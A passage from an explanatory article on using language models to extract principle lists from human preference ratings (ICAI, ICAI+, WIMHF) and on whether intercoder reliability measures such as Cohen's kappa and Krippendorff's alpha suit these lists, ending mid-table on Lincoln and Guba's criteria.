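# Reliability standards for machine-generated explanations of what human raters value

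## Preference ratings, principle lists and codebooks

A preference rating records which of two texts a person judged to be better. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these ratings in large numbers to train new models and rank existing ones. The ratings do not include reasons, so researchers have begun using language models to read a set of ratings and write a short list of principles that would account for them, such as "select the more polite output". How far to trust such a list depends partly on its reliability, and social scientists have worked on a similar problem for decades. Qualitative researchers, who study interviews, news reports and other unstructured material, sort what they read using a written list of categories, and have developed tests of whether other people would sort it the same way.

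### What a rating records

Preference data usually consists of preference pairs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair as a prompt, two model responses to it and a mark for the better response. The person who chose is the rater. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) writes each pair as a triple (A, B, y), where A and B are the responses and y is the letter of the preferred one.

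The triple doesn't include the rater's reason. Someone who picked A may have found it more accurate, friendlier or shorter, or may have disliked a phrase in B. A rater's choices may not follow a single rule, since Clifford and colleagues point out that the considerations depend on context and sometimes conflict.

Developers want to know the raters' reasons because the choices shape how models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, developers fit a reward model that predicts the ratings, then train the language model to score well on it. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs without a reward model. With both methods, whatever influenced the raters is absorbed into a model's numerical weights, where it is very hard to inspect. Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors'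 votes, have the same weakness, since no one can learn from a high rank what the visitors liked.

Some of what raters like is undesirable. Findeis and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people favoured assertive or grammatically correct responses over truthful ones. A model trained on such ratings may acquire the same bias, and models with that bias will rank higher on a leaderboard built from them. Reading thousands of long responses by hand is usually impractical, and most automatic checks cover only easily measured features, such as length. A readable list of principles would help developers audit the ratings. They could also edit the list, apply it to new responses, or draw up separate lists for different users or groups.

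### What a principle list looks like

A principle is a natural-language rule offered as a reason for choices, and a principle list is the set of principles extracted from one dataset. Several papers call the list a constitution, after Constitutional AI, a training method in which people write principles and a model then judges responses by them. Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI), from Findeis and colleagues, reverses this by prompting a language model to infer principles from existing choices.

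Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI and a refined version of it on three public datasets and printed some of the resulting principles. They vary a good deal:

- "Select the response that avoids mentioning previous recipe failures."
- "Select the response that provides a conclusive and meaningful resolution."
- "Select the response that precisely follows quantitative constraints", except where that response introduces factual errors or omits key elements.

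A reader can check the recipe principle in seconds, but it applies to very few pairs and looks like a leftover from a single conversation. The "meaningful resolution" principle could apply more widely, to a story, a piece of advice or an argument, but two careful readers might well disagree about which of two endings is more meaningful. The principle about quantitative constraints, which comes from the refined procedure, is more definite and includes conditions for overriding it, but anyone applying it has to check the numbers, facts and completeness of both responses first.

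Even a list of good principles does not determine which response a rater would choose, since several may apply to the same pair and favour different responses. Clifford and colleagues therefore separate three roles. A discoverer, usually a language model, reads preference pairs and proposes principles. A coder (their word is "annotator") takes one principle and one pair and votes that the principle favours response A, favours response B, or does not apply. An executor then combines the principles into one predicted choice for each pair. The executor may be another language model that reads the whole list, or a simple rule such as majority vote.

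Coverage is the share of pairs where a coder judges that a principle applies. Reconstruction accuracy is the share of the raters' choices that the executor predicts correctly, so it depends on the executor as well as on the list of principles.

### Codebooks

A codebook is a qualitative researcher's list of categories, called codes, with definitions and rules for applying them to text. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding* (Hila and Hauser, 2025) uses the master codebook of the Comparative Agendas Project, an international network that tracks what governments and courts attend to. This codebook has 21 major policy topics and about 220 subtopics. National teams had built their own codes from local material, and the project then mapped those codes onto a common scheme so that researchers could compare countries. In the study, ChatGPT assigns summaries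 of US Supreme Court cases to one of the 21 major topics each.

The national teams coded inductively, deriving codes from their own data, while ChatGPT coded deductively, applying codes that were already fixed. Hila and Hauser note that many projects do both in turn, building a scheme on part of the material and then applying it to the rest.

In *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models*, Flathers, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a small example of ordinary practice. They generated 100 videos with OpenAI's Sora 2 from the single word "Depression" and took their initial categories from earlier literature and their own research questions. Two of them independently recorded each video's storyline, settings, objects and human figures. They measured how well the two sets of records agreed and excluded dimensions with too little agreement from the analysis. ICAI instead discards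 principles that apply to few pairs or do not help predict the choices, so a principle can remain even if two coders would apply it quite differently.

### How far the comparison holds

The parts of the two practices match fairly well:

| Qualitative research | Preference data |
|---|---|
| Text segment | Preference pair |
| Code | Principle |
| Codebook | Principle list |
| Author of the codebook | Discoverer |
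| Coder | Coder |
| Code assigned to a segment | Vote on a pair |

The left-hand column has no executor because qualitative researchers seldom need to turn a set of codes into a single predicted decision. Codes also have to meet stricter rules than principles do. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement in a program for qualitative analysis, Krippendorff asks for written definitions, examples, and mutually exclusive codes within each domain. ICAI's principles are single sentences without definitions or examples, and they overlap freely.

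A deeper difference is that interviews contain stated reasons. If a patient says that she stopped attending a clinic because nobody explained her test results, a researcher can code the remark as "poor communication", and a sceptical colleague can reread it and judge whether the code fits. The patient may be mistaken about her motives or hiding them, but the researcher still has her account to work from.

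A preference rating records only which response the rater chose. The two responses differ in length, tone, layout, factual content and much else, and the discoverer has to guess which of the differences mattered. A feature that merely tends to accompany the real reason will fit the choice equally well. If the more accurate responses in a dataset also tend to be longer, "select the more detailed response" may look like a good principle even though the raters cared about accuracy, and the text of the responses can't show which explanation is right. The coder's task, however, is much the same in both settings, so the established tests of coding apply to it with little change.

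### Reliability and validity

Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Stability means that a coder gets the same result when coding the same documents again. Reproducibility, which Krippendorff sometimes calls replicability, means that different coders get the same result when they work independently from the same written instructions. Accuracy means that the coding matches a trusted standard.

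Accuracy is the strongest evidence of reliability, followed by reproducibility and then stability. But testing accuracy requires a trusted standard, and these are rare. Where a complete one exists, there is little reason to code the material again. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) therefore recommends testing reproducibility.

For principles, a researcher tests stability by having one model vote twice on the same pairs, and reproducibility by having a different model or a person vote on them. According to *Consistency is Key* (2023), language-technology researchers routinely report agreement between coders but rarely report whether coders agree with themselves. Accuracy is harder to test because the raters' choices can be used to check the executor's predictions but not the reasons. Researchers can check the reasons only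 where they planted those reasons themselves. Findeis and colleagues did this with synthetic sets of 30 pairs, each set built from three known rules, one of which was to prefer cats over dogs. They report that the extracted principles often corresponded closely to the rules.

Agreement is evidence of reproducibility only if the coders were independent. Krippendorff warns against choosing coders who know each other well, against undocumented training, and against letting coders settle doubtful cases by discussion, because these practices raise agreement without making the written instructions clearer. Two language models trained on similar text may also lack independence. They could agree because they share assumptions that the principle does not state and that a human reader might not hold.

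Reliability is also different from validity, which is whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), treat reliability as a precondition for showing validity, but add that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. For example, if two coders are asked which of two responses is more accurate, and both pick the longer one without checking any facts, they will agree on almost every pair but will have measured length instead of accuracy.

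### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items that two coders label alike. Its defect is that coders who guess will also agree some of the time, and with two equally common labels they will agree on about half the items. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement, and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each coder assigned labels at their usual rate without regard to the item. The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that any two coders could achieve, and kappa is the fraction of it that these two achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative if the coders agreed less than expected by chance.

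Artstein and Poesio work through a case in which two coders label 100 utterances from dialogues as statements or as requests for information:

| | Coder 1: statement | Coder 1: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 2: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Coder 2: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders agree on 20 + 50 = 70 utterances, so Aₒ is 0.70. Coder 1 uses "statement" 30% of the time and coder 2 uses it 40% of the time, so by chance both would choose it for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the utterances. Both would choose "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Aₑ is the sum, 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Although the coders agree on 70% of the utterances, they achieve only about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance. The same calculation applies to two coders voting on which response a principle favours.

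The correction matters most when one label is very common. If 95% of the utterances were statements, two coders who labelled at that rate without reading anything would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. Principles with low coverage create this situation. Two coders can agree that the recipe principle applies to almost none of the pairs in a dataset and still disagree about each of the few where it might. Artstein and Poesio show that kappa then depends almost entirely on whether the coders agree about the rare label, which they consider the proper test. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, also discusses the effect of unbalanced labels and recommends publishing confidence intervals and an analysis of where the coders disagreed.

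### What Krippendorff's alpha adds

Kappa in its original form handles two coders and unordered labels. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of coders, even when some judgments are missing, and can count some disagreements as worse than others. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha estimates chance agreement from all the coders' pooled labels, while kappa uses how often each coder assigns each label, and specialists dispute which is right.

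Hayes and Krippendorff illustrate these features with five people who read 40 newspaper articles about an election and rated how each portrayed the challenger's chances, from 0 for a sure loser to 3 for a likely winner. Of the 200 possible judgments, 41 were missing. Alpha was 0.76 when the ratings were treated as an ordered scale, but 0.48 when they were treated as four unrelated labels, because most disagreements were only one step apart and the unordered version counts those as heavily as larger ones.

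The votes on a principle could also have such an order. A researcher might count "favours the first response" against "favours the second" as a full disagreement, and either of them against "does not apply" as half of one. The researcher would need to defend that choice because, as Artstein and Poesio caution, different ways of weighing disagreements give different values of alpha for the same data.

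### Thresholds

Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha are the most often quoted. Hila and Hauser give the usual version, in which values above 0.800 are reliable, values between 0.667 and 0.800 allow tentative conclusions, and lower values are insufficient. For kappa, many researchers use the bands from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Values below zero are "poor", values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect".

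These numbers are conventions, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". Landis and Koch introduced their bands to help discuss one example, two neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and called the divisions "clearly arbitrary". The University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* shows that a later author kept most of the boundaries but changed the labels, so that "substantial" became "good". Krippendorff became stricter over time, and by 2004 he was describing even 0.800 as a fairly low standard.

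Whether agreement counts as adequate can depend on the convention used. Hila and Hauser's best prompting method reached a kappa of 0.744 and an alpha of 0.746 against the human labels. Landis and Koch class that kappa as "substantial" agreement, while Krippendorff's standard for alpha would allow only tentative conclusions. Sampling error also makes adequacy harder to judge. In Hayes and Krippendorff's newspaper example, the 95% confidence interval for alpha ran from 0.71 to 0.81, so the data would very probably meet a minimum of 0.70 and very probably miss one of 0.80. A sensible minimum depends on how the results will be used. A developer looking for possible biases to investigate can accept more disagreement than one who plans to train a model on the principles.

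Anyone who offers a principle list as an account of what raters value needs to show more than a single coefficient. They need to show whether a second extraction from the same ratings would produce the same principles, whether another person or model, given a principle and a pair, would cast the same vote, and whether the list leaves out reasons that influenced many of the raters. They also need evidence that the raters chose for the listed reasons, because an executor could predict most of the choices from the list even if the raters had other reasons that usually lead to the same choice.

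## How language models extract principles from ratings

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) uses a language model to propose possible reasons for the rater's choices, one pair at a time, and then checks them against the rest of the dataset. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called WIMHF that works in the opposite order. It first uses numerical methods to find differences that recur across the whole dataset, then uses a language model to describe them. With both methods, the final list depends partly on random draws and on settings the researcher chose.

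### What ICAI tries to maximise

Findeis and colleagues state ICAI's goal as an optimisation problem:

maximise agreement(pₒ, p_M(c)) over all lists c with |c| ≤ n

Here c is a principle list, pₒ denotes the raters' original choices, and p_M(c) denotes the choices a language model M makes with the list in its prompt. Agreement, or reconstruction accuracy, is the percentage of pairs on which these choices match. The number of principles, |c|, may not exceed n.

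Without the cap, a list could contain a separate principle for every pair, which would explain nothing. To choose n, the researchers tried several values on synthetic pairs with three planted rules. The model matched 52% of the choices with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. The researchers used five in most of their experiments.

The formula also includes a particular model, so a list can be judged good or bad only for the model that will use it. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the ratings in AlpacaEval, a public dataset of responses to general instructions, and extracted lists from them. With these lists, GPT-4o matched 66% of the reversed choices on new pairs, while GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, matched only 39%, which is worse than guessing.

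There are far too many possible lists of principles for ICAI to search, so it generates many candidates, scores each one separately and keeps the highest scorers. These may not be the best combination.

### ICAI's five steps on one pair

One synthetic pair answers the question "Can you help me?" The first response begins "Sure, I guess I can help" and warns the user not to expect much effort. The second is "Of course! How can I assist you?", which the dataset marks as better. The researchers built the pair from the rule "select polite over impolite answers", so the reason for the choice is known.

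To generate candidate rules, ICAI gives a language model both responses and the choice, and asks for the rules most likely to explain that choice, each in ten words or fewer. It does this twice for every pair, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt that says the selection was meant to find bad responses and requires rules that name a bad trait. Findeis and colleagues use both prompts because, in early trials, they struggled to get positive and negative rules from a single one. For the pair about help, the neutral prompt might produce "Select the response that maintains a positive and helpful tone", which appears in lists from this dataset.

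The wording of the prompt strongly affects the principles. To describe individual users of Chatbot Arena, the researchers switched to a prompt that forbids generic rules. One resulting principle favours the response that "provides context about the word 'plagiarism'".

The second step is clustering, because many pairs yield almost the same principle in different words. ICAI converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into k groups. It starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The grouping is imperfect. One published list contains both "maintains a positive and helpful tone" and "shows a more positive and proactive attitude", so the algorithm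 must have put these in separate groups.

In the third step, ICAI picks one principle at random from each group and drops the others. If a group contains a broad principle and one that mentions a detail of a single conversation, either one may be kept. ICAI never rewrites a principle afterwards.

In the fourth step, testing, a language model acts as coder. It reads each pair together with a batch of principles and votes on which response each principle favors. On the pair about help, the "positive and helpful tone" principle should get a vote for the second response, which matches the recorded choice, and a principle about historical accuracy should get "not relevant". The prompt tells the model to vote even if it is unsure, which probably raises coverage. Batching saves money, but Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answer on one principle can influence its answer on the next.

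Finally, ICAI discards principles that the coder judged relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs, along with any that don't help reproduce the choices. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

This ranking favours broad principles. Findeis and colleagues tested possible biases on 7,490 pairs from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" was relevant to 97% of the pairs, and its votes matched the raters' choices in 58% of those. A principle favouring numbered lists was relevant to only 18% of the pairs, but its votes matched the raters' choices in 72% of those. Per 100 pairs, the length principle gets about 15 more correct votes than incorrect ones and the list principle about 8 more, so ICAI would rank the broader but less accurate principle higher.

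Chance or a researcher's choice enters at each step:

| Step | Chance | Researcher's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | The model's wording varies between runs | Model, prompts, number of principles per prompt |
| Cluster | k-means usually starts from random centres | Embedding model, number of groups |
| Sample | Random draw from each group | Drawing at random instead of taking the most typical principle |
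| Test | The model's votes vary between runs | Model, prompt, size of the batches |
| Filter | None, once the votes are in | 10% minimum, ranking rule, length of the list |

The testing and filtering steps matter most. When Findeis and colleagues removed them and picked principles at random from the groups, accuracy fell from 87% to 52% on the synthetic pairs about cats, colours and ice cream, and from 66% to 41% on the reversed AlpacaEval ratings. Many of the candidate principles must therefore be poor explanations. Changes to the earlier steps had less consistent effects. For example, showing the model five pairs at a time raised accuracy on the reversed AlpacaEval ratings to 72% but lowered it on one of the synthetic datasets from 84% to 69%.

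### WIMHF's first step: a sparse autoencoder

WIMHF also starts with embeddings, but of the responses instead of the principles. It represents each response in a pair as 1,536 numbers and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. The result captures how the two responses differ, but people can't interpret it directly because a simple difference, such as "one response uses emojis", is spread over many of the numbers.

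A sparse autoencoder separates these differences. An autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. In WIMHF, an encoder reduces the 1,536 numbers to 32, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original from those 32. Training adjusts both parts until the rebuilt version is as close to the original as they can make it. "Sparse" means that most of the 32 numbers have to be zero for any one pair, and on average only about four are not. Leaving out a constant, the decoder computes

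ê = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂

where ê is the rebuilt difference, each d is a fixed pattern of 1,536 numbers that the network has learned, and each z is the amount of that pattern in the pair. With only about four patterns available per pair, the network reproduces its input best if each pattern corresponds to a difference that turns up again and again, such as the use of emojis. Each z is called a feature.

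A feature's sign shows which response has more of it. For example, a positive value for the emoji feature means that the first response has more emojis, and a negative value means that the second does. Zero means that the feature is absent from both or doesn't distinguish them. Many sparse autoencoders don't allow negative values. In the preprint of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) explain that they removed this restriction because it led the network to learn two features for the same concept, one for each response.

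Thirty-two features is very few compared with the tens of thousands that researchers need when they use sparse autoencoders to study the inner workings of language models. Movva and colleagues, who train a separate autoencoder on each dataset, found that using more features hardly improved predictions and produced redundant features that were harder to interpret. They expect that more varied datasets may need more.

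So far the method has not used the raters' choices. Movva and colleagues call the differences it has found "measurable preferences" and the differences that predict the choices "expressed preferences". If both responses in every pair expressed secular values, the ratings could not show whether raters like secular answers. Raters in two of their datasets received the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but the datasets can measure different preferences. In PRISM, where the responses came from 21 different models, the features mostly concern tone and whether a response engages with the question. In Community Alignment, where a single model wrote four responses to each prompt with instructions to express diverse values, the features mostly concern the content of the advice.

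### Describing the features and relating them to choices

In WIMHF's second step, a language model reads five response pairs with high values of a feature and describes how the responses differ. The researchers repeat this with different samples of pairs to get five candidate descriptions per feature, then keep the one that scores highest on a fidelity test.

For this test, a second language model reads the description and 300 held-out response pairs in which the feature is not zero. It records +1 if the description fits the first response better, −1 if it fits the second better, and 0 if it fits neither. Fidelity is the correlation between these answers and the feature's values. When many features are tested, some will pass by chance. WIMHF therefore keeps a feature only if its correlation is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by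 the number of features tested.

Movva and colleagues test whether each description matches the feature behind it, and ICAI has no comparable check. But with 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of only about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a description can pass and still miss much of what the feature responds to. They call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values.

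The third step is a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how a quantity affects the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. For each feature, WIMHF fits

Pr(rater chose the first response) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

where σ converts any number into a probability, z is the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. The coefficient β measures the feature's effect: a rise of one standard deviation in z multiplies the odds of choosing the first response by e^β. Including ℓ prevents a feature from getting credit merely because it accompanies longer responses. The researchers describe this control as optional and report that, without it, features resembling length appear among the preferences. So a researcher's choice at this step can decide whether length appears in the results as a preference.

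For readability, they also report the change in predicted win rate. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing the user's request lowers a response's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and headings, lists and bold type raise it by 19.

WIMHF is a poor tool for testing whether raters value accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right.

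They also compared WIMHF's top ten features with ICAI's top ten principles on each of five datasets. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 significantly predicted raters' choices after controlling for length and the other nine items on the same list, compared with 28 of ICAI's 50 principles. The test penalises overlap, and the researchers had chosen WIMHF's settings to avoid it, so the gap may partly reflect repetition in ICAI's lists.

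### Discoverer, coder and executor

Clifford and colleagues introduced the roles of discoverer, coder and executor because ICAI obscures the executor's role. Its executor is usually a language model with the whole list of principles in its prompt. When principles conflict, the model has to choose between them by some rule that isn't in the list.

In WIMHF, the autoencoder and the language model that writes the descriptions together act as the discoverer, and the regression acts as the executor. But the regression works from the numerical features, not from a coder's votes, so a description could be somewhat wrong without affecting how well WIMHF predicts the raters' choices.

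The coder's votes form a table with a row for each pair and a column for each principle. Clifford and colleagues compare four ways of turning a row into a single prediction with the usual approach, in which a language model reads the list and the two responses and never sees the votes:

- Majority vote picks the response that more principles favour.
- Priority vote follows the applicable principle that was most accurate on the training pairs.
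- A decision tree asks a learned sequence of questions about the votes.
- LightGBM, a standard machine-learning program, combines many trees.

Suppose three principles, each right 60% of the time, favour response A, and a fourth, right 75% of the time, favours response B. Majority vote predicts A and priority vote predicts B. Both predictions are consistent with the list of principles, because it includes no rule for weighing them.

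A decision tree can in theory represent any rule for combining votes, but some rules need enormous trees. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to reproduce a majority vote among d principles exactly, where d is odd. For 29 principles, the tree needs at least 16,384 end points. Trees small enough for a person to read therefore tend to behave more like priority vote, using only a few of the principles.

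The experiments use three datasets and six language models. AlpacaEval supplies 520 training pairs and 128 test pairs, while Chatbot Arena and PRISM each supply 800 training pairs and 400 test pairs. The models are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1. Each model discovers principles, codes the pairs and acts as an executor on each dataset, which gives 18 configurations. To compare coders, the researchers also had every model vote on a sample of the principles each of the others discovered.

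They ran all models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable next word and removes most of the randomness from its output. They also included every pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever response came first. Their confidence intervals describe variation among the 18 configurations, so they don't show how much the results would change if someone repeated the same extraction.

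The version of ICAI in this study generates 400 candidate principles, reduces them to 100 by clustering and selects 30. It differs from the original only in how it makes that final selection. It adds principles one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs, whereas the original ranks each principle separately. Clifford and colleagues prefer the new method because ranking tends to select near-duplicates, since a slightly different wording of a high-scoring principle will also score well. The two selection rules gave noticeably different lists but similar accuracy on the test pairs.

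### Rewriting principles with ICAI+

ICAI+, from the same paper, changes the discoverer so that it tests candidate principles early, on a sample of at most 100 training pairs, and tries to repair the mediocre ones.

The coder votes on the sample pairs one by one. After 20 or 50 pairs, depending on the configuration, ICAI+ drops any principle that has applied to fewer than 2% or 4% of them. In most configurations, a principle that has applied to more than four pairs must also be right at least 55% of the time. If its accuracy is between 55% and 65%, the discoverer receives the principle with some of the pairs it got wrong and some it got right, and must add conditions or exceptions that correct the failures and preserve the successes. The new version joins the pool of candidates, and the process continues until 50 principles have passed.

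The rewritten principles are longer and more conditional. One favours the response that describes features more specifically, unless the user asked for something short or simple. The discoverer has had to reconcile a principle like this with several other pairs, so it no longer summarises just one.

Early filtering adds its own randomness, since a principle that is right 65% of the time in the long run will fall below the 55% minimum almost a quarter of the time if it has only five applicable votes. ICAI+ also needs about 2,000 language-model calls for discovery, compared with about 100 for ICAI, and it raised the language-model executor's accuracy on test pairs by only about one percentage point.

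### Other changes to the discovery step

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, had already tried to make ICAI's principles less specific. Their own runs of ICAI had produced the principle "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", which refers to a hot sauce. Their first version prompts the discoverer for more general principles and picks the principle closest to the centre of each group instead of drawing one at random. Their second version groups the preference pairs before generating any principles, using embeddings of content, style and sentiment, and gives the discoverer three similar pairs at once.

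On response pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset with numerical scores at least two points apart, accuracy rose from 71.2% with ICAI to 73.8% with the first version and 76.2% with the second. On ordinary pairs from a harmlessness dataset, where the responses differ more subtly, all three stayed between 60% and 61%. Better prompts and grouping seem to help mainly when the responses already differ clearly.

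Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, object that a single explanation of each choice misses much of the reasoning behind a complex judgment. They have a language model play several personas who debate why the rater preferred one response, then derive principles from the competing arguments. On two benchmarks of preferences in creative tasks, this method predicted preferences better on average than other principle-based methods. The debate produces more hypotheses to choose from, but the personas have no more information than a single model about the rater's actual reasons.

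People's own reasons can enter at the discovery stage, as in Grounded Constitutional AI, the method of *Beyond Preferences* (2026), or later as corrections, as in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026). In the second paper, a discoverer reads pairs of options without seeing which was chosen and gives reasons for choosing each side. A language model condenses these reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "public" to "private" for moral dilemmas. A language model then compares options on each dimension, and the researchers use the scores to find the direction in the embedding space that best matches the dimension. They use people's choices only to estimate how much weight a person gives to each dimension.

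After each choice, the program can show the person what it has inferred, in words such as "love" or "indifferent", and the person can confirm, remove or change the inference. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films. Restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and participants' corrections improved them further.

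Neither experiment involved responses from language models. The dimensions captured only 6% of the variation among such responses, compared with about 14% to 17% among moral dilemmas, films and wines.

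## Whether reliability standards suit interpretive work

Agreement measures such as kappa and alpha belong to content analysis, in which researchers turn texts into counts and want others to be able to repeat the counting. Many qualitative researchers have different aims, and some think testing their work for agreement damages it. A language model that guesses why someone preferred a response is arguably interpreting too, so the list of principles it produces might also deserve an exemption from agreement tests.

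The case for testing principle lists has three premises:

- Researchers offer a list as a public description of what raters value, and other people will act on it.
- A description that other people will act on should not depend on who produced it.
- Agreement between coders shows whether it does.

### How well the premises hold

Developers have reason to act on principle lists. A developer who found "select the more assertive response" near the top of a list might drop some of the ratings or retrain a model, which would affect the model's users. A bad principle would do little harm, however, if a researcher used the list only to decide which pairs to look at next.

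The requirement that a description not depend on who produced it could mean that any competent analyst would have written the same list of principles. Few people hold historians to that standard, since two who read the same archive will write different books, and both may be good. The requirement could also mean that other people can apply each principle and get the same result, whoever wrote it. Developers need at least this second kind of reliability, because if the coder took "a conclusive and meaningful resolution" to mean a happy ending and the developer takes it to mean a surprising one, the developer will change the wrong thing.

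Measuring agreement between coders tests whether other people can apply a principle. Disagreement between careful coders is more informative than agreement, because it probably means the wording left them to fill in the meaning for themselves, while agreement may come from clear wording or from shared assumptions. Coding tests the wording only when coders work independently, and McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, reserve the word "reliability" for independent coding.

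### The reflexive objection

Thematic analysis is a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning, called themes, in qualitative data. Some versions use a codebook and measure agreement between coders. Reflexive thematic analysis, which Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed, does neither. The researcher codes the material, rereads it and changes the codes as her understanding develops. On this view, she makes the themes, and she should explain how her social position and experience shaped the result.

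Suppose a researcher who once cared for a sick parent interviews other carers and notices that they often apologise before complaining. She builds a theme about guilt. A colleague without that experience codes the same apologies as politeness. Content analysts would treat the disagreement as a fault in the codebook and tighten the definitions. A reflexive researcher might say that the first researcher's experience let her notice something, and that a definition tight enough for both to apply in the same way would have left it out.

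In a 2023 article that Glessmer (2026) quotes, Braun and Clarke write that reflexive approaches "embrace researcher subjectivity as a resource for research" and reject the idea that coding can ever be accurate. If they are right, two coders who agree are no closer to the truth and may simply have learned to read the material in the same way.

Clarke, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *Being Really Confidently Wrong*, connect this to a broader division between "small q" and "Big Q" research. Small q researchers use interviews and coding but usually keep quantitative standards such as objectivity, while Big Q researchers reject those standards. Clarke and colleagues surveyed 163 qualitative researchers about reviewers' and editors' comments that clashed with their methods. Most described reviewers who applied small q expectations to all qualitative research, and some had changed a paper against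 their own judgment to get it published. Earlier studies of peer review had found the same problem, including demands for intercoder reliability scores.

Yet for the survey, Clarke and colleagues chose a descriptive method that they compare to codebook analysis. They wanted to summarise what many people reported, and they object to applying one standard to all qualitative work, whatever its purpose.

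The reflexive objection works against anyone who treats agreement between coders as proof that a theme is true. Content analysts distinguish reliability from validity, so they need to claim only that different readers understand a written code in much the same way. O'Connor and Joffe (2020), in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, acknowledge that some researchers consider agreement tests inappropriate or unnecessary, but argue that the tests can make coding more systematic and easier to communicate. The tests can have these benefits even if the data have no single correct reading.

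### When agreement measures fit

To see what researchers do in practice, McDonald and colleagues sampled papers from two conferences on how people use computers, held between 2016 and 2018. They found 251 qualitative papers that described their analysis. Only 32 of these, about one in eight, reported a measure of agreement between coders, while 139 described reaching agreement in some way, often through discussion. Whether papers reported a measure varied with the method. Ten of the 27 papers that mentioned a codebook did, but none of the 13 ethnographic papers did.

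McDonald and colleagues advise against reliability measures when developing the codes is itself part of the analysis, when one researcher works alone or is immersed in the setting, when participants' own interpretations drive the analysis, or when the coding takes little interpretation. They recommend these measures when several coders must be consistent, or when researchers apply an existing codebook or plan to report quantitative results.

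They followed this advice in their own review. Two of them had to split hundreds of papers and decide which counted as qualitative, a judgment on which they might differ, so both first coded the same 70 papers. They reached a kappa of 0.849 and then divided the rest. They didn't calculate agreement when the task was only to record whether a paper reported a certain practice.

By these criteria, the steps of ICAI need different treatment. The discoverer develops codes, so a low match between two discoverers isn't automatically a fault. The coder applies fixed principles to thousands of pairs, and researchers publish the results as percentages, which meets two of the conditions for measuring agreement. In an example from McDonald and colleagues that closely resembles voting on principles, researchers sorted tweets into "affirm", "deny", "neutral", "unrelated" and "uncodable", and then tested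 whether the coders agreed. A principle like "select the response with more bullet points" doesn't need this test, because a program can count the bullet points.

McDonald and colleagues also warn that aiming for reliability can make researchers less sensitive to complex concepts, and that rigid expectations may push some perspectives aside. The same could happen with lists of principles. If researchers kept only the principles on which coders agreed almost perfectly, the lists would contain mostly rules about length and formatting, and would omit principles about kindness or good judgment even if raters cared about those more. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the vague principles and printing the agreement figure beside every principle, so that readers know which ones to treat with caution.

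### Lincoln and Guba's criteria

Some qualitative researchers want standards of quality but not the ones they associate with measurement. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba offered a widely used alternative in their 1985 book *Naturalistic Inquiry*:

| Criterion | What it requires | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | The people studied would recognise the account | Internal validity |
| Transferability | Readers get enough detail to judge whether it applies elsewhere | Generalisability |
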